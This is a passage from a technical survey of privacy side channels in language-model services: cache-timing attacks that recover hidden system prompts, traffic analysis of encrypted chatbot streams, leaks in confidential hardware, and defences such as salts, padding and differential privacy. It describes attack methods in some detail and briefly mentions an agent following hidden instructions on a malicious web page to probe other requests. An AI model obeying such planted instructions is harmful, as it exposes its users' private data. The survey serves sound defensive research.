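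A relay cannot always fix this by opening more accounts. Anthropic allows at most 100 workspaces per organisation, so a relay with a thousand customers would have to put some of them in the same workspace. Resellers that store or read the prompts they forward are a separate problem, because they need no side channel.

### Recovering prompts one piece at a time

An attacker can reconstruct a prompt by repeatedly guessing how a known beginning continues and checking whether each guess hits the cache. Song, Pang and colleagues demonstrated this on their own servers in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024). Their classifier distinguished hits from misses for individual tokens with 99% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. They reconstructed hidden system prompts, the standing instructions that an application adds to every request, with an average accuracy of 89%, using about 111 queries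 per recovered token. The method assumed a stable network connection and required timing measurements in advance.

They also attacked semantic caches, which store finished answers and reuse them for questions with similar meanings. They could tell with 81.4% accuracy from one trial, and 95.4% from five, whether somebody had asked a similar question.

PromptPeek, an attack published in 2025, used the order in which answers returned to recover cached prompts. SGLang, another open-source serving program, could give priority to requests with longer cached matches, so a correct guess at a prompt's text was answered before wrong ones. Addagada gives the attack's success rate on SGLang as 99% to 100%. The attack recovered less text once more than about 200 people were using the server, because the server ran short of memory and deleted cached prompts sooner.

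Free text has become harder to reconstruct on vLLM, which no longer allows blocks of one token. With blocks of 16, an attacker must guess all 16 tokens correctly, out of about 10⁸³ possible combinations, before seeing any signal. Larger blocks do not protect templates, where the attacker might have to guess only an eight-digit number. Ordinary language can also be predictable. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026), in *CacheSolidarity*, ran a detection tool on three public collections of chat prompts and found personal information in 19% to 27% of the prompts. When these details were hidden, a standard language model could guess 23% to 53% of them.

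### Does a busy server hide the signal?

Most of these attacks measure how quickly the server answers the attacker's own guess. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, tested how well this works on a vLLM server that was also handling real users' requests. The average difference in response time between cache hits and misses, divided by the ordinary variation in response times, was 0.78 under normal traffic and 0.21 after two programs began sending extra requests. Adding more programs made no statistically detectable difference.

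As load rose, the chance that a randomly chosen cache hit would look faster than a randomly chosen miss fell from 65% to about 53%, where 50% is guessing. It partly recovered to 57% under the heaviest load. A separate system with two GPUs showed the same drop, but two small trials on SGLang were inconclusive. Pennas and colleagues also found that load hid the timing difference, while longer matches and larger models made it clearer.

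Abu Bakar concludes that tests on quiet servers can overstate how reliable an attack would be, but explicitly does not claim that traffic is a defence. An attacker could wait for a quiet period or repeat the measurement on other prompts. The results also cover only the response time of the guess itself, and a server gives off other signals.

### Three ways to defend a cache

The simplest defence is to stop accounts from sharing cached blocks. vLLM lets the operator attach a cache salt to each request and includes this value in the first block's label. Because each label depends on the one before, a different salt changes every later label, so requests can share blocks only if they have the same salt. If the operator derives salts from authenticated identities, customers cannot choose one that matches somebody else's.

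Addagada's KVGov system derives each customer's salt from a secret key, which adds about 1.3 microseconds per request. The larger slowdown comes from customers no longer sharing cached prompts. In Sun and Xiao's *Isonomy* experiments, separating accounts cut a busy server's throughput by 5.5% when most reuse was within accounts, and by about 20% when many accounts used the same documents.

An operator can reduce this loss by adding the salt only after the public part of a prompt, such as an application's standard instructions. Sun and colleagues estimated that this would raise a relay's costs by 1.7% to 2.5%, whereas separating everything would make them 2.3 to 3.1 times as high. They based the estimate on replaying sampled conversations after long public instructions, with assumed prices. Other users can still find out that somebody has used the public part, and the operator has to judge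 correctly where the private part begins.

Selective sharing tries to make that judgement automatically. SafeKV, described in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, keeps new blocks private until a detector decides they are not sensitive. If the detector wrongly clears a sensitive block, its text is exposed. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues, monitors how blocks are reused instead. It allows the first reuse of a stored block by a different user, then marks the block and restricts further reuse. It achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and 30% lower delay than separating users completely. However, the first reuse is enough to confirm a guess.

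The remaining approach, used by *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026), keeps the shared cache and adds delay. Mirage counts how many different continuations people have tried after a sensitive beginning. Once the count passes a limit, Mirage delays the whole answer so that a cache hit looks like a miss, while the GPU moves on to other work. In tests, Mirage reduced three published attacks to about the level of guessing, with up to 1.6 times the throughput of isolation. Yan and Zhang do not claim to hide the first few guesses, so Mirage protects better against reconstruction than against someone checking a single known text.

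KVGov's optional random noise, with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, stopped almost all simulated PromptPeek attacks. It had no effect on another simulated attack, which tested directly whether a text was in the cache. Addagada treats noise as an addition to salts, not a substitute for them.

### Where the saved time goes

These delays are designed to hide the faster response to the request that hits the cache. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) showed that other requests also reveal the hit.

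A server processes prompts in steps, each with a maximum number of tokens. vLLM's default limit was 2,048 on the main GPU tested. The server fills each step from the queue in order of arrival and starts the next as soon as one ends. If 1,024 tokens of the request at the front are already cached, the server skips them, and every request behind it moves forward by 1,024 tokens. In the test, each of the 16 requests waiting behind such a hit finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier.

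A very small hit can cause a larger shift in when later requests finish. If the waiting requests exactly fill each step when a prompt's first 16 tokens are cached, those tokens do not fit without the hit, and the overflow makes nearly every later request finish one step later. Sun and Xiao measured shifts of 156 to 162 milliseconds from a 16-token hit, although the request with the hit was barely faster.

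An attacker can therefore send a guessed text together with unrelated requests and time the unrelated ones. Sun and Xiao measured success by the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. An advantage of 0 means the attacker does no better than chance, and 1 means the attacker is always right.

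They ran an eight-billion-weight model on one GPU and replayed a 2023 record of conversation traffic from Microsoft's Azure cloud. When traffic used up to half the server's capacity, a single guess had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. An earlier version of the test did much worse on 256-token texts, so they corrected its design, then repeated the corrected test with every setting fixed in advance.

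These results fit with Abu Bakar's. For a 1,024-token text on a loaded server, the guess's own response time gave an advantage of at most 0.19, so load hid the signal that earlier attacks used but not the shift in the other requests.

Even a high advantage can produce many false alarms when the text is rarely in the cache. Sun and Xiao calculated that at least 62% of positive answers would be right if one candidate in 100 were cached, but the lower bound falls to 14% if one in 1,000 were. The attack works best when the attacker has a short list of likely texts. In one test, a simulated user asked questions about 48 Wikipedia articles, and the attacker, who knew when the user asked, had to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing.

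At three-quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mostly because the server sometimes deleted the cached text before the attacker checked. Spreading requests evenly over four servers cut the advantage of a single guess to between 0.02 and 0.11, but honest users would also find the cached text less often. Sun and Xiao ran the attack only on their own servers, and they did not extend it from checking for known texts to reconstructing unknown ones.

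### What the attack means for delays and selective sharing

Sun and Xiao assumed a perfect defence that made the response to the guess identical to a miss. The unrelated requests still gave the attacker an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Mirage also leaves the GPU free to start the next request sooner after a hit, so the same argument should apply to it.

Random delays on every response work only if they are long, because an attacker can average over several requests. For cache hits of at least 1,024 tokens on an idle server, KVGov's noise left the attacker with an advantage of about 0.99. Reducing the advantage to 0.1 took average delays of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response.

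Selective sharing leaves the timing of shared text visible. Against CacheSolidarity, the attack detected the first reuse by another user with an advantage of 0.98. The marks that CacheSolidarity places on blocks also leaked information, because they affect how much of a later request can use the cache, and reading them gave an advantage of 0.97 to 0.98.

### How much can users gain from a shared cache?

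Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to any defence. In one world, Alice's account sends a text that other accounts also send. In the other, she sends a random text of the same length. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two worlds, which is the largest difference in the probability of anything another account could observe. This distance equals the best possible attacker's advantage.

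It corresponds to δ in the DP inequality with the DP ε set to 0, not to the ε of a DP guarantee. A DP guarantee of ε = 1 and δ = 0 would allow an advantage of up to 0.46.

Now suppose k other accounts have sent the text, and Bob's requests are faster because of it. If we replace the text with random text in one account's requests at a time, each replacement changes the probabilities of what Bob sees by at most ε, so all k replacements change them by at most kε. After the last replacement, nobody else has sent the text and Bob gets no speedup from it. His original speedup can therefore be no larger than a change of kε in those probabilities allows.

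If Bob's waiting time always lies between 0 and R seconds, he saves at most R × k × ε seconds on average. With R = 2, k = 10 and ε = 0.001, that is 20 milliseconds, and with ε = 0 he saves nothing. The theorem assumes that accounts stay within ordinary rate limits and do not reveal the text through their own later behaviour. It limits only what Bob gains from other people's text, so he can still benefit fully from his own earlier requests.

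The bound becomes weak when many accounts send the same text. At ε = 0.001 and k = 1,000, kε is 1, and the theorem no longer limits Bob's gain. The theorem doesn't rule out useful sharing of text that thousands of people send, such as a popular coding assistant's standard instructions, but it doesn't provide a method either. The server could share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it, but an attacker with enough accounts can send the text until the server starts sharing it and then watch for the victim's own hit.

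In principle, a provider can share a prompt cache between accounts and leak nothing. The server would simulate a schedule without sharing the cache and release every result at its simulated time. The GPU would do less work and use less energy, but users would get their results no sooner. This construction assumes one server with exact timers.

It also slows the server, because the provider cannot know exactly how long the skipped work would have taken and must make every affected step last as long as that work could possibly have taken. These pauses accumulate whether or not any hits occur. In Sun and Xiao's illustration for a continuously busy server, the pauses cancel the time saved by one 4,096-token hit within 2 to 230 seconds, depending on how accurately the provider can predict each step's duration. Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each group of people who trust one another,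 set by whoever knows the groups, such as a relay for its customers.

### Caches with a differential privacy guarantee

DP offers another way to limit what a cache reveals. *On Differential Privacy and Caching* (Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies ordinary computer caches, which hold a limited number of pages of data. Two sequences of requests are neighbouring if they differ in one request. Sequence-DP applies the DP inequality to the full record of hits and misses, and cost-DP applies it only to the total number of misses.

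Sequence-DP removes much of the benefit of caching. If any request in a sequence is replaced with a request for a page that appears nowhere else, the replacement is certain to miss. By the DP inequality, the original request must then miss with probability p, where 1 ≤ e^ε · p + δ, so p is at least (1 − δ)e^(−ε). This holds for every request, so when δ is negligible, at least about 37% of requests must miss on average at ε = 1, and at least 90% at ε = 0.1. A program that requests the same page a million times would have at least about 370,000 misses on average at ε = 1, compared with one in an ordinary cache.

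This result does not apply directly to prompt caches. Sequence-DP protects Alice's request from an observer who sees whether that request itself hit the cache. In a language-model service, only Alice normally sees that, and she already knows what she sent. A service can therefore let her reuse her own prompts freely, as it does when each account has its own salt.

Cost-DP adds far fewer misses, but it needs δ above zero. When every request is for a different page, every request misses. As with running times, if δ were 0, a total number of misses that is impossible for one sequence would be impossible for all, so every sequence would have to miss every time. With a small positive δ, Ghazi and colleagues can convert any caching method into a private one. The number of extra misses grows in proportion to the size of the cache, and only slowly with the number of requests.

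This suits cases where an observer sees only how long a whole job takes, and Ghazi and colleagues suggest combining it with Ratliff and Vadhan's timing privacy. It gives little protection against a customer who times each reply, because the total can stay the same even when different requests hit the cache.

### What commercial services let customers see

Sun and Xiao's attack requires the attacker's requests to wait in the same queue as the victim's. In their later paper *Isonomy*, they tested whether this happens on the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini services. In each trial, one request carried either a very long new prompt or one of 64 tokens. They checked whether the timing of short requests sent just before and after it revealed which prompt it carried.

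A request's own response time easily revealed whether it carried the long prompt, with an advantage between 0.79 and 0.997. For requests sent just after it, the estimated advantage was about zero at all three services, and the largest upper bound was 0.037. One likely reason is that large services spread requests over many machines. A cache hit changes a server's workload by less than the long prompt did, so the calculated advantage of using these later requests to detect a hit is at most about 0.074. The tests covered one smaller model from each company, over one or more days, so other models or routes may behave differently.

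On such services, hiding only the faster response may be enough. *Isonomy* shares one cache among all accounts but treats every request as private by default. When a request hits text from outside its group, the system holds the answer until it would have been ready without the hit, and reports and bills the request as a miss. Estimating that time is complicated, because the request might have gone to a different server if the text had not been cached.

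On eight GPUs, an attacker who timed the guess directly gained an advantage of at most 0.07, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. On two GPUs, the system kept about 98% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing. Separate caches for each account kept 94.5% when most reuse was within accounts and 80% when accounts shared documents. For requests that hit the cache, the system's median wait for the first token was 0.28 seconds longer than under unrestricted sharing. Most of the benefit therefore goes to the operator, as the theorem suggests, though users might gain from cheaper or less crowded servers.

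Sun and Xiao isolate individual requests because even people who share an account may need protection from one another. Otherwise, someone who steals an account's access key could check the account owner's recent prompts. An AI agent that reads a malicious web page might also follow hidden instructions to test what other requests in the same account contain.

The protection still depends on predicting how long the work would have taken. Mixture-of-experts models use different parts of the network for different text, so prompts of equal length can take different times. On one such model, a version of *Isonomy* that ignored this left attackers an advantage of 0.71 to 0.87, and accounting for the kind of text reduced it to at most 0.034. An operator would also need to repeat the test for shared queues after changing how it distributes requests, since moving the same traffic onto fewer machines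 could make one customer's cache hits visible to another again.

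## What does encrypted chatbot traffic reveal?

An observer on the victim's network only has to record the size and timing of each encrypted message, whereas an attacker probing a shared cache has to send requests to the same service as the victim. DP training doesn't hide message size or timing.

Web services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the standard protocol for secure connections. TLS usually encrypts data without changing its length, then adds a fixed number of bytes. An encrypted message containing only "rash" is therefore three bytes longer than one containing only "I".

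Most chat services stream their answers, sending each token as soon as the model has written it so that the user can start reading. The observer may then see a 300-token answer as 300 messages, each with its own size and arrival time. If the service sent the answer as a single message, the observer would learn only its length and how long the user waited.

### Reading text from token lengths

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used message sizes to reconstruct chatbots' answers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several smaller companies were then streaming tokens without padding, so an observer could work out each token's length in characters.

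Lengths alone leave many possibilities. If the observer knows that someone has a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun, there are about 796,000 possible English combinations. The researchers trained a language model to turn sequences of lengths into sentences. They gave it the previous reconstructed sentence as context and trained it on sample answers from the target chatbot, which tends to reuse phrases.

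The first version of the paper reported reconstructing 29% of answers and inferring the topic of 55%. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) gives the later figures as 27% and 53%. A reconstruction counted as a success if its meaning was at least 50% similar to the original's, so successful reconstructions were not necessarily word for word.

Cloudflare responded by adding a random amount of padding to each token. By 2025 the chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were grouping tokens and padding the groups. However, *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of deploying a chatbot and found full defences in only one.

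They then tried to recover both sides of a conversation from the other six. The attacker first sends thousands of questions to the same application and records the traffic, then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic looks most like the victim's. A language model writes an answer that fits the victim's token lengths, and another model guesses the prompt. About 95% of the reconstructions passed the 50% similarity test.

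That figure overstates the attack's success on the medical questions, which all followed a template. The recorded prompts the attacker started from were already 94% similar in meaning to the victims' prompts, and the full attack raised this to at most 96%. The results on legal text are better evidence. The character-by-character similarity between reconstructed and real answers rose from 42% to 90% for DeepSeek's chatbot, but only to 49% for GPT-4o's programming interface (API), which grouped tokens. For the users' prompts, it rose from 31% to about 45%.

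### Recognising a topic

A government looking for people who ask a chatbot about a banned subject may be able to find them by recognising the subject, without reading the text. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the subject of a conversation, using 28 models from major providers.

The researchers wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to each model. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. To keep caches from affecting the timings, they added random extra spaces to every question. They then trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted messages, and tested them on 20 wordings left out of the training data.

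A classifier gives each conversation a score, and the attacker flags those that score above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic. Recall is the share of on-topic conversations that the attacker flags. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The researchers report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and guessing would score about 50% on these data.

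The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models, and above 98% for 12 of them. Message sizes alone were usually enough. Scores were lower for Google's Gemini models, which sent many tokens in each message (82% to 84%), and for Amazon's Nova models (71% to 78%).

Real traffic would contain a much higher share of unrelated conversations than this test did, so McDonald and Bar Or also projected precision with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, projected precision was 100% when the attacker caught a fifth of the money laundering conversations.

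These projections rest on very few observations. For OpenAI's o1-mini, precision was 100% at 20% recall but 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,300 unrelated conversations would cause that drop. Seeing no false alarms in 2,300 conversations does not rule out a rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, an attacker would raise ten false alarms for every target conversation, and if the attacker caught a fifth of the targets, only about 2% of the flagged conversations would be targets. *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft's own account of the research, also describes the precision figures as projections limited by the amount and variety of the data.

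The test also covered only one question in many wordings, so the classifiers may have learned to recognise the usual answer to that question rather than a whole subject. However, more training data improved the attack, and a patient observer could collect more or watch several conversations by the same person.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) tested broader categories in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They sent 60 prompts, divided among six kinds of task such as summarising and writing code, to ten models 100 times each. Their classifier identified the model 97.7% of the time and the kind of task 76.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing the task. It always chose from a list of known answers, which a real observer would not have.

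### Timing that depends on the text

Many services speed up their models with speculative decoding. A small model, or some other fast method, drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The service can send several tokens at once when the draft is right but only one when it is wrong, so predictable text arrives in larger bursts than unusual text. Carlini and Nasr (2024), in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used timing differences of this kind to tell medical conversations from coding ones, with precision above 90% on open-source systems.

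Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (*When Speculation Spills Secrets*, 2024) measured the bursts by message size instead. They ran a chatbot on a cloud server more than 1,500 miles away and tried to identify which of 50 known medical questions a user had asked. They were right 77.6% of the time when the model's answers varied little and 24% when the answers varied a lot, compared with 2% for guessing. In local tests on three other systems where the user rephrased the questions, the highest accuracy was 19% to 40%, depending on the system. Padding every token to the same length would not stop this attack, because the number of tokens in each message would still vary.

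The total length of an answer also leaks information, even without streaming. Each token takes roughly the same time to generate, so the response time reveals about how many tokens the answer contains. *Time Will Tell* (Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie, 2024) used this to identify the target language of translations. A model may need many more tokens to write a sentence in one language than in another, so an attacker can infer the language from the number of tokens and the sizes of the encrypted input and output. Timing responses from cloud servers identified the target language with an average precision of 76% to 83% on three models, when the attacker could combine up to 50 requests from the same user.

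In another test, GPT-4o classified texts and explained its choices. Its explanations ran longer for some classes than for others, which let an attacker infer the class 74.7% of the time over the internet. The worked examples in the prompt had exaggerated the difference in length.

### What padding and batching achieved

McDonald and Bar Or warned providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had deployed defences by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October, while other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add a field of random length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar.

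The researchers measured three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect:

| Defence | AUPRC without it | AUPRC with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding, as deployed by Microsoft | 97.5% | 92.9% | Larger messages |
| Sending five tokens at a time (simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small groups |
| Adding fake messages (simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

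Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk to its padded service. The attack still scores 92.9% there, but small drops in the score matter when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, one model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% when the attacker caught a tenth of the target conversations. A better classifier could raise the precision, since the padding has no proof of privacy.

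Sending more tokens in each message hides more from an attacker. Gemini 1.5 Flash sent about 55 tokens per message, and the attack's projected precision against it was below 1%. Alibaba's Qwen models sent about four, and the projected precision against them was still 100% when the attacker caught a fifth of the targets.

Padding hides sizes but not timing. In *NetEcho*, Zhang and colleagues estimated padding's effect by testing how well an attacker could identify one of ten medical topics from the bursts alone. Accuracy fell from 98% to 73% for DeepSeek's chatbot. For GPT-4o, whose bursts carried almost no information, it fell from 73% to 11%, about the same as guessing.

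Wei and colleagues stopped their attack by padding the text in every message to 1,024 bytes, which made the text 230 times as large. Total traffic would grow much less, because services already send formatting with each token. DeepSeek's API, for example, uses 264 bytes per token, so a one-token message would grow about fivefold. Adding up to 48 random bytes increased traffic less. It reduced the attack's accuracy to near guessing for two of three systems, but left it at 27% to 34% for the third.

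Many people use applications built on a provider's API, and these can undo the provider's defences. The application receives padded groups of tokens, unpacks them and often sends them on to the user one at a time. *NetEcho* identified the medical topic 92% of the time for a chatbot built this way on GPT-4o, compared with 73% for direct use of the API.

### Traffic shaping with differential privacy

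*NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) gives network traffic a DP guarantee by sending it through a tunnel with a device at each end. The sending device holds outgoing data in a queue. At regular intervals, it measures the queue's length, adds Gaussian noise, and sends that many bytes. If the noisy number is larger than the queue, the device fills the gap with dummy data, which look the same once encrypted. If it is smaller, some of the real data wait for a later interval. Anything the network does to the data afterwards is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

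Two streams of traffic count as neighbouring datasets if their sizes differ by no more than a fixed number of bytes in any short window. In tests on video, the window was five seconds and the limit was 2.5 megabytes, which covered 99% of the differences between the videos. The guarantee limits how well an observer can tell whether someone watched one video or another.

NetShaper's ε therefore protects the content of a user's connection from someone on the network, whereas a training ε, such as VaultGemma's, protects the training text from anyone who uses the model. The training ε is fixed once training ends, but NetShaper's grows for as long as the connection lasts. With ε = 1 for each five seconds, the total ε is 8.9 for a five-minute video and 38.8 for an hour-long one.

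Strong privacy guarantees require a lot of noise. For a total ε of 1 over four measurements, the standard deviation of the noise was 18 megabytes, several times the size of a typical video segment. At ε = 200, the standard deviation was below 0.3 megabytes. That was still enough noise to defeat a classifier that had identified unprotected videos more than 99% of the time, although Sabzi and colleagues acknowledge that ε = 200 is too large to mean much as a guarantee. Longer intervals between measurements also add delay, with small web responses taking about 30 milliseconds when measurements were 10 milliseconds apart and 77 when they were 100 apart.

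NetShaper's guarantee also assumes that the device always finishes its work within each interval. Its time limits, like Hermetic's, come from measurements, so an unusually slow run could break the guarantee.

Sabzi and colleagues did not test chatbots, but their formula gives a rough idea of the overhead. Suppose every answer is at most 4,000 bytes long, so any two differ by at most 8,000. If the system measures the queue once a second, with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶ each time, the noise has a standard deviation of about 42,000 bytes, ten times the length of the longest answer. A 20-second answer would have a total ε of about 5 and need roughly 340 kilobytes of dummy data. The system would send nothing in about half of the seconds, so the text would arrive unevenly. Sharing a tunnel among many users would spread this overhead.

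### Is some leakage inevitable?

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, argue that any efficient system carrying different kinds of traffic must leak something. They prove a lower bound on the mutual information between the traffic and its content, which is the number of bits an observer learns on average. For two equally likely kinds of content, the most there is to learn is one bit. Their bound is

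I ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) · (ρ(D − 2LC) / 2)².

D is the difference between the two kinds of traffic in a measurable average, such as average message size, before transmission. C is the most the system can change the traffic before it reaches the observer, for example by padding or delaying it. L is how strongly the measured average responds to such changes, and ρ is the share of the difference that remains in the observer's records.

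Suppose the measurement is on a scale from 0 to 1, with D = 0.5, L = 1, C = 0.1 and ρ = 1. The bound is then about 0.016 bits, so the leak is certain but may be small. If C rises to 0.25, the bound falls to zero and the theorem no longer applies.

The conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that C is small. Liu and colleagues justify this assumption on the grounds that padding uses bandwidth and delays annoy users. The theorem shows that a limited disguise cannot hide a large enough difference, but not that a system has to limit its disguise. When Sabzi and colleagues sent all their videos at the same constant rate, their classifiers could identify one video among 40 only 2.5% of the time, the same as guessing.

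Constant-rate traffic uses a lot of bandwidth for video but could use little for text. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces only about 225 characters per second. A chatbot could send 1,000 bytes every second for one minute after each question, whatever the length of the answer. This would use 60 kilobytes, less than the DP noise in the example above, and would delay each piece of text by up to a second. An observer would learn when the user asked something, but nothing about the answer from its size or timing. Answers that took longer than a minute would need a longer slot, and the observer could tell which ones were long unless every answer used the same slot.

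## Does confidential hardware limit the operator to the private output?

An eavesdropper on the network sees only encrypted messages, but the operator of a service normally holds the data. The central model of DP accepts the operator's access because it trusts the curator. Confidential hardware can put a program in the curator's place. The operator still owns the machines, but the processor is supposed to stop the operator from reading what the program is working on, so that only the noisy results come out.

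Google has built such a system, called Confidential Federated Compute, and its researchers have published both attacks on it and fixes. The attacks work because the operator can still see the length of the machines' messages, how much memory the machines use and, with more effort, which parts of memory they access.

### Releasing data only to approved code

A confidential virtual machine (CVM) shares a server with other virtual machines. A hypervisor controls them all, including when the CVM runs and which memory it gets, but it cannot read that memory because the processor encrypts it. AMD's version of this technology is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX.

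Encrypted memory would not help if the operator loaded a program that printed whatever it received. Remote attestation deals with this by having the hardware compute a fingerprint of the software in the CVM and sign it with a secret key. Anyone can then compare the fingerprint with that of a published program.

A phone cannot check every server that will handle its data, because much of the processing happens after the phone has gone offline. The design in *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) therefore gives the decryption keys to a separate service, which does the checking later. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe the version that Google uses in production:

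1. The phone downloads an encryption key, evidence that the key comes from the approved key service, and an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the data and the ε and δ they must use.
2. The phone checks that the key service's software and the policy both appear in a public log. This stops the operator from showing different phones different versions.
3. The phone encrypts its data, ties them to the policy and uploads them.
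4. A CVM later asks the key service for the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the attestation matches a program in the policy.
5. The program combines many people's data and adds noise. The result stays encrypted until the key service has recorded that the program used those data.

The record in the last step enforces the privacy budget. The key service keeps this record in the same memory as the decryption keys, so an operator who restarts the service to erase the record also destroys the keys.

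Google uses the system to learn what people record with Recorder, an app on its Pixel phones. Inside a CVM, a language model assigns each transcript to a topic, and the program releases noisy counts of the topics. The model processes each upload separately and keeps no state between them, so each upload affects only its own topic assignment. The DP guarantee therefore holds whatever instructions the analyst gives the model. An analyst could tell the model to choose an unusual topic whenever a transcript mentions Alice, but the noise would still hide whether that count was 0 or 1.

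The privacy unit is less clear. Cheu and colleagues treat each upload as a separate unit, while Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* reports a user-level ε of 1 for the Recorder analysis. The two descriptions agree only if each user contributes one upload. Cheu and colleagues plan to let the program group uploads by user.

The operator can also invent users and submit data for them. DP accounts for this, since its guarantee must hold whatever the other records contain, but the operator can exploit any step without noise. For example, the program limits how many topics one person can contribute to and scales the noise to that limit. Suppose it set the limit at the exact 83rd percentile of topics per person, and the operator wanted to know whether Alice contributed to one topic or two. The operator could add 82 invented users with one topic and 17 with two. Alice's number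 would then be the 83rd of 100 in ascending order, so the limit would equal her number, and the amount of noise would reveal it. Google's program avoids this by estimating the percentile privately, on a random subset of uploads that it leaves out of the main count.

### Training models and summarising chats

*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used the same key service to train language models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. In the older system, each phone computed its own contribution to the model and had to be available when the server needed it. A Japanese model trained this way drew on 8.5 million phones in 38 days. In the new system, phones only have to upload encrypted data, and Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days.

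Having all the uploads at the start lets the program space each phone's contributions as far apart as possible, so it needs less noise. In a live test, an English model matched the production model on typing speed, with a privacy loss of 0.215 instead of 0.641, measured in zCDP. By the standard conversion at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these are ε values of about 4.7 and 8.3.

The operator cannot read the uploads but can see which ones each training round uses. VaultGemma's guarantee depends partly on attackers not knowing which text each round used. Google cannot claim the same benefit for Gboard, because the operator has this information. Daly and colleagues suggest shuffling the uploads verifiably, or having the program fetch more of them than it needs.

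Usage statistics for chatbots raise a similar problem. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarise conversations and leave out private details, which gives no formal guarantee. *Urania* (2025) describes a method that instead groups conversations with a DP algorithm, so its guarantee does not depend on a language model finding every private detail. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) reports that Google used Urania to study how people generate and edit images. Urania's guarantee does not by itself stop the operator from seeing the conversations, and Tandon lists private clustering inside confidential hardware as future work.

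### A message that was 27 bytes longer

Cheu and colleagues say their system does not yet protect against side channels. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks*, by four Google researchers, shows how an insider could exploit two of them.

For large jobs, Google divides the uploads among several CVMs. Each one counts its share and sends the counts to a central CVM, which sums them and adds the noise. The messages between CVMs are encrypted but contain exact counts, so their length depends on the raw data and the post-processing rule does not cover it.

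In the example, the program counts people by app and type of phone. The insider invents Android users of Reddit, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube, which creates five groups. The target uses Reddit. If the target has an Android phone, the program increases a count that already exists, and the message is 190 bytes long. If the target has an iPhone, the program adds a sixth group, and the message is 217 bytes long. The insider only has to watch the network to learn which phone the target has. As with Alice's slow query, the combined guarantee has δ = 1, because each length occurs in only one of the two cases.

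The repair adds random padding, using the shifted Laplace noise that can only lengthen a message. The program first calculates the most that one person could change the length, which is possible because it limits how many groups a person can join and how long each group's name can be. If that maximum were 100 bytes, the padding would average about 950 bytes at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴, whether the message had 200 groups or 2,000. The padding doesn't grow with the number of groups, so in tests with 256 to 2,048 groups, the relative overhead halved each time that number doubled. The tests used δ = 10⁻⁴, which is fairly loose, and the padding also uses some of the privacy budget.

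### Memory that grows at a predictable point

The second attack uses the amount of memory a CVM occupies, which the host's ordinary monitoring tools can track. The program keeps its counts in a table, which standard software enlarges whenever the number of groups reaches certain fixed thresholds. An insider can add invented users until the number of groups is just below a threshold, then let in the target's upload. If the upload belongs to an existing group, the table stays the same size. If it starts a new group, the table grows and the host records a burst of memory activity. The researchers measured such a burst when they added one new entry to a common type of table that already held about 713,000 entries.

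The proposed repair makes the moment of growth random, using a standard DP algorithm called AboveThreshold. The algorithm watches a running number and reports when it passes a limit:

1. Add Laplace noise to the limit once, and keep the noisy limit secret.
2. Each time a new group appears, add fresh Laplace noise to the number of groups and compare the result with the noisy limit.
3. If the result is below the limit, carry on. If it is above, enlarge the table and draw a new noisy limit for the next size.

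The privacy loss does not grow with the number of comparisons. Alice's upload can change the number of groups by at most 1, and shifting the limit's noise by 1 offsets that change for every "not yet" answer at once. Only the final "enlarge now" answer needs a separate part of the privacy budget.

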